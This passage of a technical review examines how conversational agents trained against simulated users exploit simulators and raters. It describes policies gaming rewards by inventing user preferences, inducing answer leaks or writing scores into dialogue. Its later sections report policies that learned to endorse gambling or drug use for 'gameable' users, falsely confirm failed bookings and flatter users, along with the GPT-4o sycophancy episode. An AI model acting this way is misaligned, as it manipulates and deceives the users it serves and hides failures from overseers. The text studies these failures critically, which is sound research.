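The *Explorer* then plays out a conversation between a client with a goal and a consultant who can read and change the database. The final state of the database becomes the target. The target is achievable because the consultant reached it while the triggers were active. The pipeline rewrites the client's side as instructions for a simulated user, leaving out tool names and internal record numbers. Zeng and colleagues generated 20,000 tasks this way, across eight fields such as retail, healthcare and finance.

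To score an agent, a program counts the rows that occur in the current database but not in the target, or the other way round. It ignores automatic record numbers and timestamps. Call this distance Dₜ after turn t, and D₀ at the start. The *proximity score* is

Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / (D₀ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward for a turn is the change in proximity, or a fixed penalty if the agent tries to break a rule:

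rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ if the change succeeds
rₜ = −λ if the database rejects it

In the hotel example, four rows need their status changed to "cancelled". Each counts twice, because the wrong version of the row is absent from the target and the right version is absent from the current database. The starting distance is therefore 8. Ignoring ε, a clumsy but eventually successful agent might earn these rewards:

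| Agent's action | Distance | Proximity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | |
| Cancels the first booking | 6 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Cancels the second | 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Cancels a fifth booking that should stay | 6 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Attempts a change that the rules forbid | 6 | 0.25 | −λ |
| Restores the fifth booking | 4 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Cancels the third | 2 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Cancels the fourth | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |

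The rewards add up to 1 − λ. The agent gains nothing by damaging a record and repairing it, because the two rewards cancel. An agent that stops after three bookings reaches a proximity of 0.75 but still fails the separate final-success test, which requires a distance of zero.

The formula's cap and its way of counting rows have odd effects. If the agent cancels the fifth booking first, the distance rises to 10, but the cap keeps proximity at 0, so the agent isn't penalized right away. Its first correct cancellation then earns nothing, because it only brings the distance back to 8. A missing row counts once and a wrong row twice, so adding a booking earns half as much as correcting one, regardless of which matters more to the customer.

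Zeng and colleagues give every turn the conversation's ordinary GRPO advantage and add the turn reward rₜ only when it is negative. They leave out positive rewards because a step can make progress without being the best step available.

The paper describes the adjustment as suppressing harmful steps even in successful conversations, but it is often too small to do that. If two of eight conversations succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73. The mistaken cancellation in the table lowers this to 1.48 for that turn, so training still makes the mistake more likely, though by slightly less than it would without the adjustment. With a reward of −0.25 and eight conversations per group, the total for a turn in a successful conversation is negative only when all eight succeed, because the ordinary advantage is then zero. The adjustment also provides a training signal in that case, whereas plain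 GRPO would learn nothing from the group.

On TAU2-Bench, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 40.7% before training, 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 successful conversations, and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the same model scored 77.5% after imitating all 20,000 conversations. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 72.1% with full imitation and 71.8% with reinforcement learning. The checked reward thus made up for having fewer examples to imitate, but it added little beyond what imitating the full set achieved. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing.

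### What a database check leaves to the simulated user

A mechanical check removes rating errors, but the simulated user still determines what information the policy receives. In LOGIGEN, the simulated user makes the requests, answers the questions and sends the signal that ends the conversation. If it omits a fourth booking that the task requires, or ends the conversation after the third, the policy gets no reward for final success even if it did everything it was asked to do. A policy can also learn phrasings that get extra hints from a predictable simulator, a risk that Zeng and colleagues tested separately.

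The check also covers only what the database records. The rules for LOGIGEN's company travel desk require the agent to verify the user's identity and get an explicit "yes" before every change. But the database may end up the same either way, so the agent could learn to skip both steps because they take time. The check may also miss a false explanation, a rude remark, or the agent reading another employee's file without changing it.

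A single target can also be too strict, because it is whatever state one simulated client and consultant happened to reach. If two hotels suit the traveller equally well and the simulated user's instructions don't settle the choice, the check counts a booking as wrong when the agent picks the hotel that isn't in the target.

### Advice drawn from private thoughts

A simulated user may write "OK, thanks" after a private thought that the answer missed the point. None of the rewards described so far uses such thoughts directly. Coached On-Policy Self-Distillation, a method from Phan and colleagues, turns them into short notes on how the agent's reply could have been better.

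In the paper's example, the agent is supposed to argue against mandatory climate disclosure by companies but keeps arguing for it. The simulated user agrees, but remarks in its private thoughts that the agent is repeating itself. In its note, the coach suggests acknowledging the value of transparency and then asking whether it needs a legal mandate. The agent could have learned from a scalar reward only that it had failed to change the user's mind.

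The note enters training as a weight on each token of the agent's original reply. Let ρ be the token's probability with the note in the model's context divided by its probability without the note. The weight is

g = ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

which is the paper's formula in a slightly different form. The researchers set β to 5. If the note leaves a token's probability unchanged, its weight is 0.5. If the note raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 0.88, and if it lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the weight is 0.03.

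Training then adds a second loss to that of GRPO:

total loss = GRPO loss − α · average of (g · ln π(token))

with α = 0.01. The new term makes the agent's own tokens more probable in proportion to their weights. It never directly penalises a token, but tokens with low weights lose out to the others over many samples. It also provides a training signal when all the conversations in a group earn the same reward and GRPO provides none.

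Phan and colleagues prove that reweighting tokens in this way improves the policy if, at every point the new policy reaches in a conversation, the coach tends to give larger weights to tokens that lead to better results. The proof doesn't show that any actual coach does this.

In the experiments, agents trained with plain GRPO averaged 29.54 across nine simulated users that they had not met in training. Coaching raised the average to 31.09, with the same simulator used for both kinds of training. Scores did not rise in every environment, however. Averaging the published scores over the nine users gives the following results, leaving out Claude Opus 5 for PersuadeGym because of its refusals:

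| Environment | GRPO | GRPO with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| TurtleGym | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| FunctionGym | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| TauGym | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| PersuadeGym | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| IntentionGym (not used in training) | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| TelepathyGym (not used in training) | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| SearchGym (not used in training) | 49.4 | 51.5 |

The coached agent did worse in IntentionGym with all nine users. This is surprising because the environment tests whether an agent can uncover what a user has left unsaid, which feedback from private thoughts ought to teach. The agent also did slightly worse on average in TauGym, which uses the customer-service tasks from TAU-Bench. The overall gain of about 1.6 points has no error margin, and its exact size depends on how the environments are weighted. The paper describes the overall scores as means across environments, but they don't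 match a simple average of the eight published scores.

Coaching also raised rewards late in training when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3 played the user, so the method doesn't depend on a purpose-built simulator. It is less clear that the private thoughts are responsible. The researchers compared coaching with no coaching, but not with a coach that reads only the public conversation, which could also have detected that the agent was arguing for the wrong side. The thoughts are a language model's guesses about what a user might be thinking, so the coach's advice may also omit faults that the simulator misses.

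## How policies overfit to the simulator they train with

Training can go wrong even when the reward scores every conversation correctly, because all of those conversations are with the simulated user. Real users may reply differently, leading to conversations unlike those in training. How much this matters depends on how often the replies differ and on what the policy has learned to do.

### A limit on the gap

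Suppose a conversation has n user turns and ends with a reward between 0 and 1. *Total variation* measures how far simulated replies differ from real ones at a given turn:

e = ½ · sum over replies of |P_real(reply) − P_sim(reply)|

If real users accept an offer 75% of the time, simulated users accept it 80% of the time, and both otherwise refuse, then e = 0.05.

Suppose the same policy talks to a real user and a simulated user side by side, and a single random number between 0 and 1 determines whether each accepts the offer. Both accept if the number is below 0.75 and both refuse if it is above 0.80, so their replies differ only 5% of the time. A shared draw like this exists for any two distributions, and the replies then differ with probability e.

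As long as the replies have been the same, the policy has the same transcript in both conversations, so with shared random draws it writes the same next message. The chance that the conversations part at any one turn is at most e, and the chance that they ever part is at most n times e. Conversations that never part earn the same reward, and the rewards of the others differ by at most 1. Writing J for the expected return,

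|J_real − J_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ n · e

With n = 5 and e = 0.05, the simple limit on the right is 0.25 and the tighter one in the middle is 0.23. Under the simple limit, a policy that scores 0.80 in training could score as low as 0.55 with people. The uncertainty doubles when we compare two policies, because the simulator's scores may be too high for one and too low for the other. In principle, an improvement of less than 0.5 in training could correspond to no improvement with people.

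*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound that grows with the square of the conversation's length. The proof allows a reward after every turn, so a conversation that goes wrong early can lose reward at every later turn. The paper's experiments give a single reward at the end of the conversation, so the linear bound is enough for them.

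Both bounds assume that the same rule scores real and simulated conversations. If the simulated user's approval is the reward, errors in that approval add to the error the bounds cover.

The bound also stops being useful once n · e reaches 1, which with five turns happens at e = 0.2. If e is measured on exact wording, it is close to 1 for almost any two users, because there are so many ways to phrase a reply. These differences in wording are harmless if the policy reacts only to what the user means, since e can then be measured on meaning instead. But a policy that has become sensitive to its simulator's phrasing can fail with a user who means exactly the same thing and words it differently.

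### Why training amplifies the simulator's errors

Wang and colleagues define the e in the bound as an average over the trained policy's conversations with real users. Developers can more easily check a simulator against recorded conversations with an older assistant, but those recordings may not contain the situations that the new policy creates.

An invented example shows how quickly e can change. Suppose simulated and real customers behave identically, and 60% of them make a booking, except when the assistant claims that they have already agreed to one. Simulated customers go along with this claim 90% of the time and real customers 10% of the time. Before training, the policy makes the claim in 1% of conversations:

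| | Average e | Return in simulation | Return with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (claim in 1% of conversations) | 0.008 | 0.603 | 0.595 |
| After training (claim in every conversation) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both rows use the same simulator. It looked almost perfect before training because the policy seldom reached the situation that the simulator got wrong.

A simulator whose errors cancel out on average can still mislead training. If simulated customers dislike something that real ones would welcome, the policy stops doing it, so that error no longer offsets the moves the simulator overrates. For example, if ten moves each succeed half the time with real people, and the simulator independently overrates or underrates each by 20 percentage points with equal probability, the chance that it overrates at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. Training will favour an overrated move, and the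 policy will have a 70% success rate in the simulator but 50% with real people.

*Simulator exploitation* means gaining reward through behaviour that works on the simulator but not on real users. The policy can do this without detecting that it is talking to a program. GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group's average, regardless of why.

### LOGIGEN's temperature experiment

Zeng and colleagues looked for this effect by varying how predictable the simulated user was. A language model's *temperature* T controls how random its choices are. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.1, a 60% to 40% choice between two words becomes 98% to 2%.

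They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of the LOGIGEN tasks, without the usual imitation stage. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at temperature 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. At intervals during training, they tested both policies on TAU2-Bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and then with GPT-4.1.

The policy trained at low temperature earned more reward in training and reached its plateau sooner. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held up until the end of training, but its score with GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The policy trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 stayed level or kept rising, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature policy.

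Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the low-temperature policy learned phrasings that reliably drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. But they include no transcript of this, and a more ordinary explanation fits the curves equally well.

The reward came from comparing databases, so the policy could have exploited the simulator only by getting it to reveal information. The simulator had the full task description and was told to reveal only what each step required. If some question made DeepSeek-V3.2 state all its requests at once, the policy could complete more tasks by asking it, but the same question might not work on GPT-4.1.

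A policy can also overfit to one writing style without any such trick. After hundreds of steps of near-identical messages, it might rely on a stock phrase that always came before a refund request, and misread a customer who worded the request differently. Its score would also hold up with DeepSeek-V3.2 and fall with GPT-4.1. The higher training reward doesn't settle the question either, because the two reward curves come from different environments, and a predictable customer is easier to serve.

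The experiment does support the claim that further training made the policy worse with a different user, rather than merely ceasing to help. But this evidence appears to come from only one training run per temperature. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a spread of 6.1 percentage points between three runs with identical settings on comparable booking tasks.

Two tests could separate the explanations. In the first, another model paraphrases DeepSeek-V3.2's messages without changing their content. If the late policy fails on the paraphrases, wording is the problem. The second test counts how many task details each simulator reveals per question, before and after step 700. If the count rises only with DeepSeek-V3.2, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

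LOGIGEN's training recipe may also have made overfitting more likely, because it switches off GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. The policy behind LOGIGEN's headline score was trained at temperature 1.0, but that score also comes from a test with the training simulator, and the overfitted policy looked fine in that kind of test too.

### Exploits that researchers have described

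*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. It studies an assistant that can ask five questions about a user's preferences before answering a medical, mathematical or everyday reasoning problem. Each simulated user has a hidden profile, such as wanting plain language or a worked example, and typically cares about two to four of the many possible criteria. The reward depends on how well the answer suits that profile.

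When the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on every answer, a policy trained with GRPO learned to begin messages with "You mentioned" and attribute to the user preferences that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A real user would probably object, or at least be confused. The simulator accepted these claims, plausibly because it was told to be cooperative, and its replies may confirm the policy's guesses or reveal further details. The evidence for this exploit is more convincing than the evidence for LOGIGEN's because both the policy's behaviour and the simulator's response are documented.

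The simulator may also reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to edit documents and tutor students in mathematics. Their simulated users had the target document or correct solution in their prompts so that they could give sensible feedback. The researchers report that simulators that were only prompted tended to reveal this material early and accept wrong answers. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs for several kinds of training, tested with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the user.

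| Training | Document's similarity to the target (BLEU) | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| RL on fixed conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| RL with a prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| RL with a simulator trained to copy Qwen3-235B | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the model worse at editing than it was before training, and its output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. This is consistent with the policy having learned to rely on leaked text that the test user didn't provide, but the scores alone don't prove it. Training with the same kind of simulator also improved performance in mathematics.

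Wang and colleagues put more weight on agreeable users, arguing that such users give a policy unearned success signals. That explanation doesn't fit their own reward, which is based on comparing the final document or answer with the correct one, so the policy gets no reward when a simulated user accepts a wrong answer. Agreeable users instead harm training by ending the conversation before the policy can be trained to correct its mistake. The policy can exploit these early endings only if the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, or if short conversations score higher whether or not the task was finished.

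Policies can also exploit the judge rather than the simulated user. *OdysSim* (2026) trained models to imitate human behaviour, partly in Sotopia, a set of role-played social situations that a language model grades on several scales. One model began to write grades into its dialogue, for example by claiming that the relationship score should be perfect. A second language model then detected and penalised such statements, and the detected rate fell from between 20% and 25% to nearly zero. Some of the drop could come from statements that the detector no longer recognised, since the same detector was used for both the penalty and the measurement. A more realistic conversation partner would not have fixed this fault, because the partner's replies did not earn the reward.

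### Random sampling and several simulators

Raising the simulator's temperature is the easiest remedy, and LOGIGEN's curves suggest that it helps. It makes a stock phrase less reliable and exposes the policy to more varied wording. But the replies still come from the same model with the same prompt. If that model accepts invented statements 90% of the time at temperature 1, a policy can still earn reward by inventing them.

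Zeng and colleagues propose using different models as simulators but did not test this. A simple calculation shows why it might work. Suppose a policy trains with k simulators in equal shares, and a trick gains g with one of them and loses c with each of the others. The average effect is

(g − (k − 1)c) / k

With four simulators, a trick that exploits one of them raises the total reward only if it gains more there than three times its average loss on the others. This protection disappears if the simulators all share the weakness, as the three simulated callers of 2005 did. Language models trained in similar ways to be helpful may share many more weaknesses than those callers did.

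Policies do not always do better when tested with the simulator they trained with. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained policies with one of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, simulating the user. After four passes through the tasks, each policy did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes the ordering had reversed, although the advantage should have widened if overfitting simply grew with training.

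### Users with different habits

Personas change a simulated user's behavior as well as its wording. Suh and colleagues found that they helped, though less than fine-tuning the simulator on real users' turns. Bose and colleagues instead made their test user passive, so that it answered briefly and volunteered nothing. This leaves less to exploit with an invented statement, but the passive user's temperament is also fixed, and a policy could presumably learn to exploit its habits too.

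Bao and colleagues ran the most careful test of imperfect users. Prompting a simulator to be vague can also change what it wants or knows, so they left the simulator alone and damaged its messages on the way to the agent. A program replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" with a fixed probability. The simulated user, gpt-oss-120b, had no way of knowing which sentences were lost. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters under each condition, using GRPO, and tested every policy with clear and damaged messages (success in percent):

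| Sentences masked in training | TAU2-Bench retail, clear | TAU2-Bench retail, 40% masked | ToolWOZ bookings, clear | ToolWOZ bookings, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training on damaged messages did not make the policy better at handling them. On TAU2-Bench, the policies trained with masking did worse than the one trained without it in 22 of 24 comparisons across checkpoints and test conditions, by 7.2 points on average. The small improvements on ToolWOZ are within the spread between identical runs. Mixing clear and damaged messages, or increasing the damage gradually, recovered between 7% and 29% of the lost performance, which is also within the noise.

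One reason may be that GRPO did little to help the policy identify what it had missed. When asked to list missing details, the policy included about half of the details it had already received. A prompt warning that messages might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after a masked message, but hardly changed its success.

Bao and colleagues' method, STAGPO, changes how the learner assigns credit. The agent keeps a hidden record of what the task needs, what is missing and how its last few tool calls turned out. Training compares both whole conversations and individual turns from different rollouts that reached the same situation. With 40% masking in training and testing, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks, compared with 72.0% under plain GRPO. The difference is smaller than the spread between identical runs, and the STAGPO policy, unlike the GRPO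 one, began with a short imitation stage. But another method that started from the same imitation stage reached only 57.9%, so that stage is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself.

These experiments tested one kind of imperfection, missing sentences, and used the same model to simulate every user. They don't rule out a benefit from simulated users who change their minds or become impatient, but they make it doubtful that adding difficulty to a simulator is enough.

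### Stopping early on a held-out simulator

LOGIGEN's retail curve suggests testing each checkpoint with a simulator other than the one used in training. A developer who did this with GPT-4.1 could have stopped at around step 600 or 700 and kept the best version, while tests with the training simulator would have given no reason to stop.

Zeng and colleagues do not report choosing checkpoints this way. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, so GPT-4.1's score for the chosen checkpoint would overstate its quality. A fair estimate needs a third simulator, or people, not involved in the choice. This method also does not reveal faults that the training and held-out simulators share. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' turns, so a held-out simulator of that kind is probably a stricter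 check than a second prompted model.

Stopping training early limits overfitting to the simulator but does not remove its cause. It also prevents the policy from learning any useful skills it would have learned later.

### Retraining the simulator

A better simulator reduces e directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play the user before they trained their policy, and the editing score rose from 26.1 to 34.6. The turns used to fine-tune the simulator, from 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations, came from Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the final test. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behaviour.

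The experiment is therefore better read as a demonstration of the bound, with Qwen3-235B standing in for the real user. When the simulator became more like the user in the test, the policy's results with that user improved. Whether results with people would also improve depends on how closely Qwen3-235B resembles them. Even in this favourable test, training on fixed conversations came within a point of the full method at editing, so much of the new simulator's benefit came from undoing the harm caused by the old one.

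Phan and colleagues also fine-tune the simulator once and then freeze it, so it isn't corrected for new behavior that the policy learns later. A stronger remedy would be to train the policy for a while, have people talk to it, retrain the simulator with their replies added to its data, and repeat. This would measure and correct e in the situations that the current policy creates, including any exploit it had just found. Wang and colleagues point to a precedent in imitation learning, DAgger, in which an expert is repeatedly asked what to do in the situations that the learner has reached.

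Updating the simulator for each new policy requires new human conversations, an expense that simulation was supposed to avoid. When a model supplies the reward, retraining that model is a similar but cheaper approach that works. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the model being trained is the simulator itself, and part of its reward comes from a discriminator, a model trained to distinguish simulated turns from human ones. Retraining the discriminator as the simulator changed kept the simulator from gaming that part of the reward. However, a discriminator can learn from existing human conversations, while a simulator that has to respond to a new policy needs data on how people respond to that policy.

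## Manipulation learned from simulated approval

The exploits described so far work on simulators and would probably fail with people. A policy can also learn to win approval in ways that work on people and harm them. For example, someone with a gambling problem may give a high rating to a chatbot that tells them to keep playing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained policies on simulated ratings and found that they learned this behavior and more harmful ones. The implications for real users are less clear, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' weaknesses into the prompts.

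### Ratings as the reward

The main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model that had already been safety-trained. It played the assistant in four environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none repeated during training.

| Environment | What the simulation specifies | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, and wants approval for it | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
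| Booking-assistance | The booking tool always fails, the user can't see this, and the user dislikes errors | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it if they do | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political-questions | The user has one of four political outlooks and prefers replies that share it | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

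After each reply, a language model rates the reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each number. Llama-3-8B did the rating in three environments. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for action-advice because they found Llama-3-8B too unrealistic there.

The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. It doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect. In each round, the current policy holds new conversations, the best-rated sixteenth are labelled good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, and KTO updates the policy.

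Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too, and an algorithm that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one model or algorithm, though all the models tested were small and from 2024.

The conversations were also very short, ending after one reply in therapy-talk and political-questions and after two in the other two environments. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up over a long conversation.

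### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people who ask for help with a habit want to hear hard truths, so they divided the users into two groups. In the rating model's prompt, they specified that "gameable" users with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and that the others wanted to be told not to.

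The policy received notes from supposed earlier sessions but not these instructions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else much as it had before training.

The researchers also tested a policy trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of a simulated user, a man three days clean of methamphetamine who asks about taking a little to get through the week. The versions differed only in his listed character traits. The policy recommended taking the drug to the version described as dependent and helped the other look for alternatives.

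A simple calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Let b be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the policy has seen. Suppose that endorsing a harmful plan raises the rating by g if the user is gameable and lowers it by l otherwise. Endorsing pays on average when

b · g > (1 − b) · l, or b > l / (g + l)

If the policy can identify gameable users perfectly from the notes, b is either 0 or 1, and how common those users are doesn't matter. If it has no information about the user, b is 0.02, and endorsing raises expected reward only when g is more than 49 times l.

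The policy still needs enough examples to learn which users are gameable. A companion post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share. On a service with millions of users, 2% would provide plenty of examples.

A policy can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible, possibly because that description made the safety-trained model more careful. But a program had assigned both the colour and the ratings, so the colour predicted the ratings far more reliably than most real traits would.

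The policy made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it could distinguish gameable users from the others only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users were gameable here too. If only 2% were, the policy would need stronger evidence that a user was gameable before endorsing a harmful plan became worthwhile.

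### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced harm only slightly, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved the policy's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harm even without the safety data. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger its harmful behaviour.

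The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the policy learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked everywhere, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful replies. The policy still learned to be more approving, because the milder replies the judge missed got higher ratings when they were more approving. It eventually wrote replies far worse than any it had been rewarded for. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation.

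In booking-assistance, the filter largely stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by suggesting that all the subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. The judge missed this even though it could see the failed tool call and its prompt listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

Asking the policy to reason before answering did not help either. Its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

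### Did the policy find a human weakness?

Williams and colleagues regard their results as a warning about training on real users' feedback. The booking environment supports this best, because real customers can't see a failed tool call either, so a false confirmation would please them too, at least until they tried to use the ticket. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) distinguishes weaknesses that everyone has, such as this one, from those of particular people. Withholding information about individual users from the policy might keep it from singling them out, but it can still learn about a universal weakness from the feedback alone.

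Training also produced tactics that the rating prompt did not suggest, such as asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in this weather. The prompt specified only that the user dislikes errors and long or repetitive replies.

For personal weaknesses, the 2% experiment means the warning holds even if very few real people approve of harmful replies. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect that some do, including that people like having their views confirmed and usually rate a reply before its consequences appear. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

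The prompts support a narrower interpretation. The simulated gambler rewards encouragement because the researchers instructed the rating model to reward it. When asked at the talk how to tell whether a user is gameable, Carroll replied that "we're setting it up ourselves". The action-advice environment makes harmful choices turn out pleasantly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Even the booking policy's instructions contained a hint that users wouldn't know about an error unless the policy mentioned it.

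This experimental design could not have shown that vulnerable users are rare. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings.

The expected harm from training on simulated approval depends on how many real users reward harmful replies and on what a policy learns when some of them do. The experiments provide strong evidence about what a policy learns, but they assume the number of vulnerable users. The expected harm depends heavily on that assumption in therapy-talk and less in booking-assistance, although users who gave their rating after the trip would penalize a false confirmation.

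### Vulnerable users that nobody planned

A developer can also include vulnerable users without meaning to. In the environment of *RLVER*, which trains a policy on a simulated user's mood, 24.6% of the profiles describe users who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied this share between 0% and 50% while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The policy had no notes about its users, and their opening messages did not reliably indicate what they wanted.

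The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's members had found half of the posters at fault. Judges labelled a reply as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming anything they had done wrong.

According to the main judge, the original model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault and 61% of the others. After training without validation-seekers, the policy still endorsed 34% to 36% of those at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, depending on the judge.

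Such a rise could mean that the policy had become worse at recognising fault, or that it had become readier to approve of everyone. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory. Let H be the share of endorsements among posters not at fault and F the share among those at fault. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

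discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion: c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses more readily. The original model's rates give d′ = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69 and c = 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. With these changes, the original model would endorse about 50% of the posters at fault and 79% of the others. The policy still separated the two groups, but it endorsed both more often.

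Asking for honesty made little difference. Among posters at fault, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who did not.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the policy learned to target users as in therapy-talk. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other posters who were at fault. This fits the calculation above. If the policy can't recognise the validation-seekers, b is about 0.25 for everyone, and endorsing raises the expected reward when g is more than about three times l. In this environment l was probably small, because replies that challenged the user were rare in training, so the policy had little chance to learn that some users preferred them.

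The researchers chose the share of validation-seekers, so these results don't measure how common such people are. They show that an ordinary-looking set of personas can make a policy more sycophantic. The findings are somewhat uncertain for other models, because endorsement rose by 6 points in one of the Llama-3.1-8B runs even without validation-seekers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their base models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. However, these models differed from their base models in several ways, and a preregistered prediction about two of them held for only one.

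### Real ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a similar problem after training on ratings from real users. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

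This is better evidence about people than any simulation, because real users supplied the ratings. But the account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the change they caused. It also describes a general shift towards agreeableness and doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory is worth watching because it could give a model the kind of personal notes about users that therapy-talk supplied.

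As in the simulated experiments, the usual tests did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect one that pleases them too much. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update.

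Simulated conversations can also misrepresent how sycophancy develops. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that sycophancy by the user and by the model reinforced each other in conversations with real users, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn. A test with simulated users could therefore miss an escalation that would happen with real ones.

### From approval to real harm

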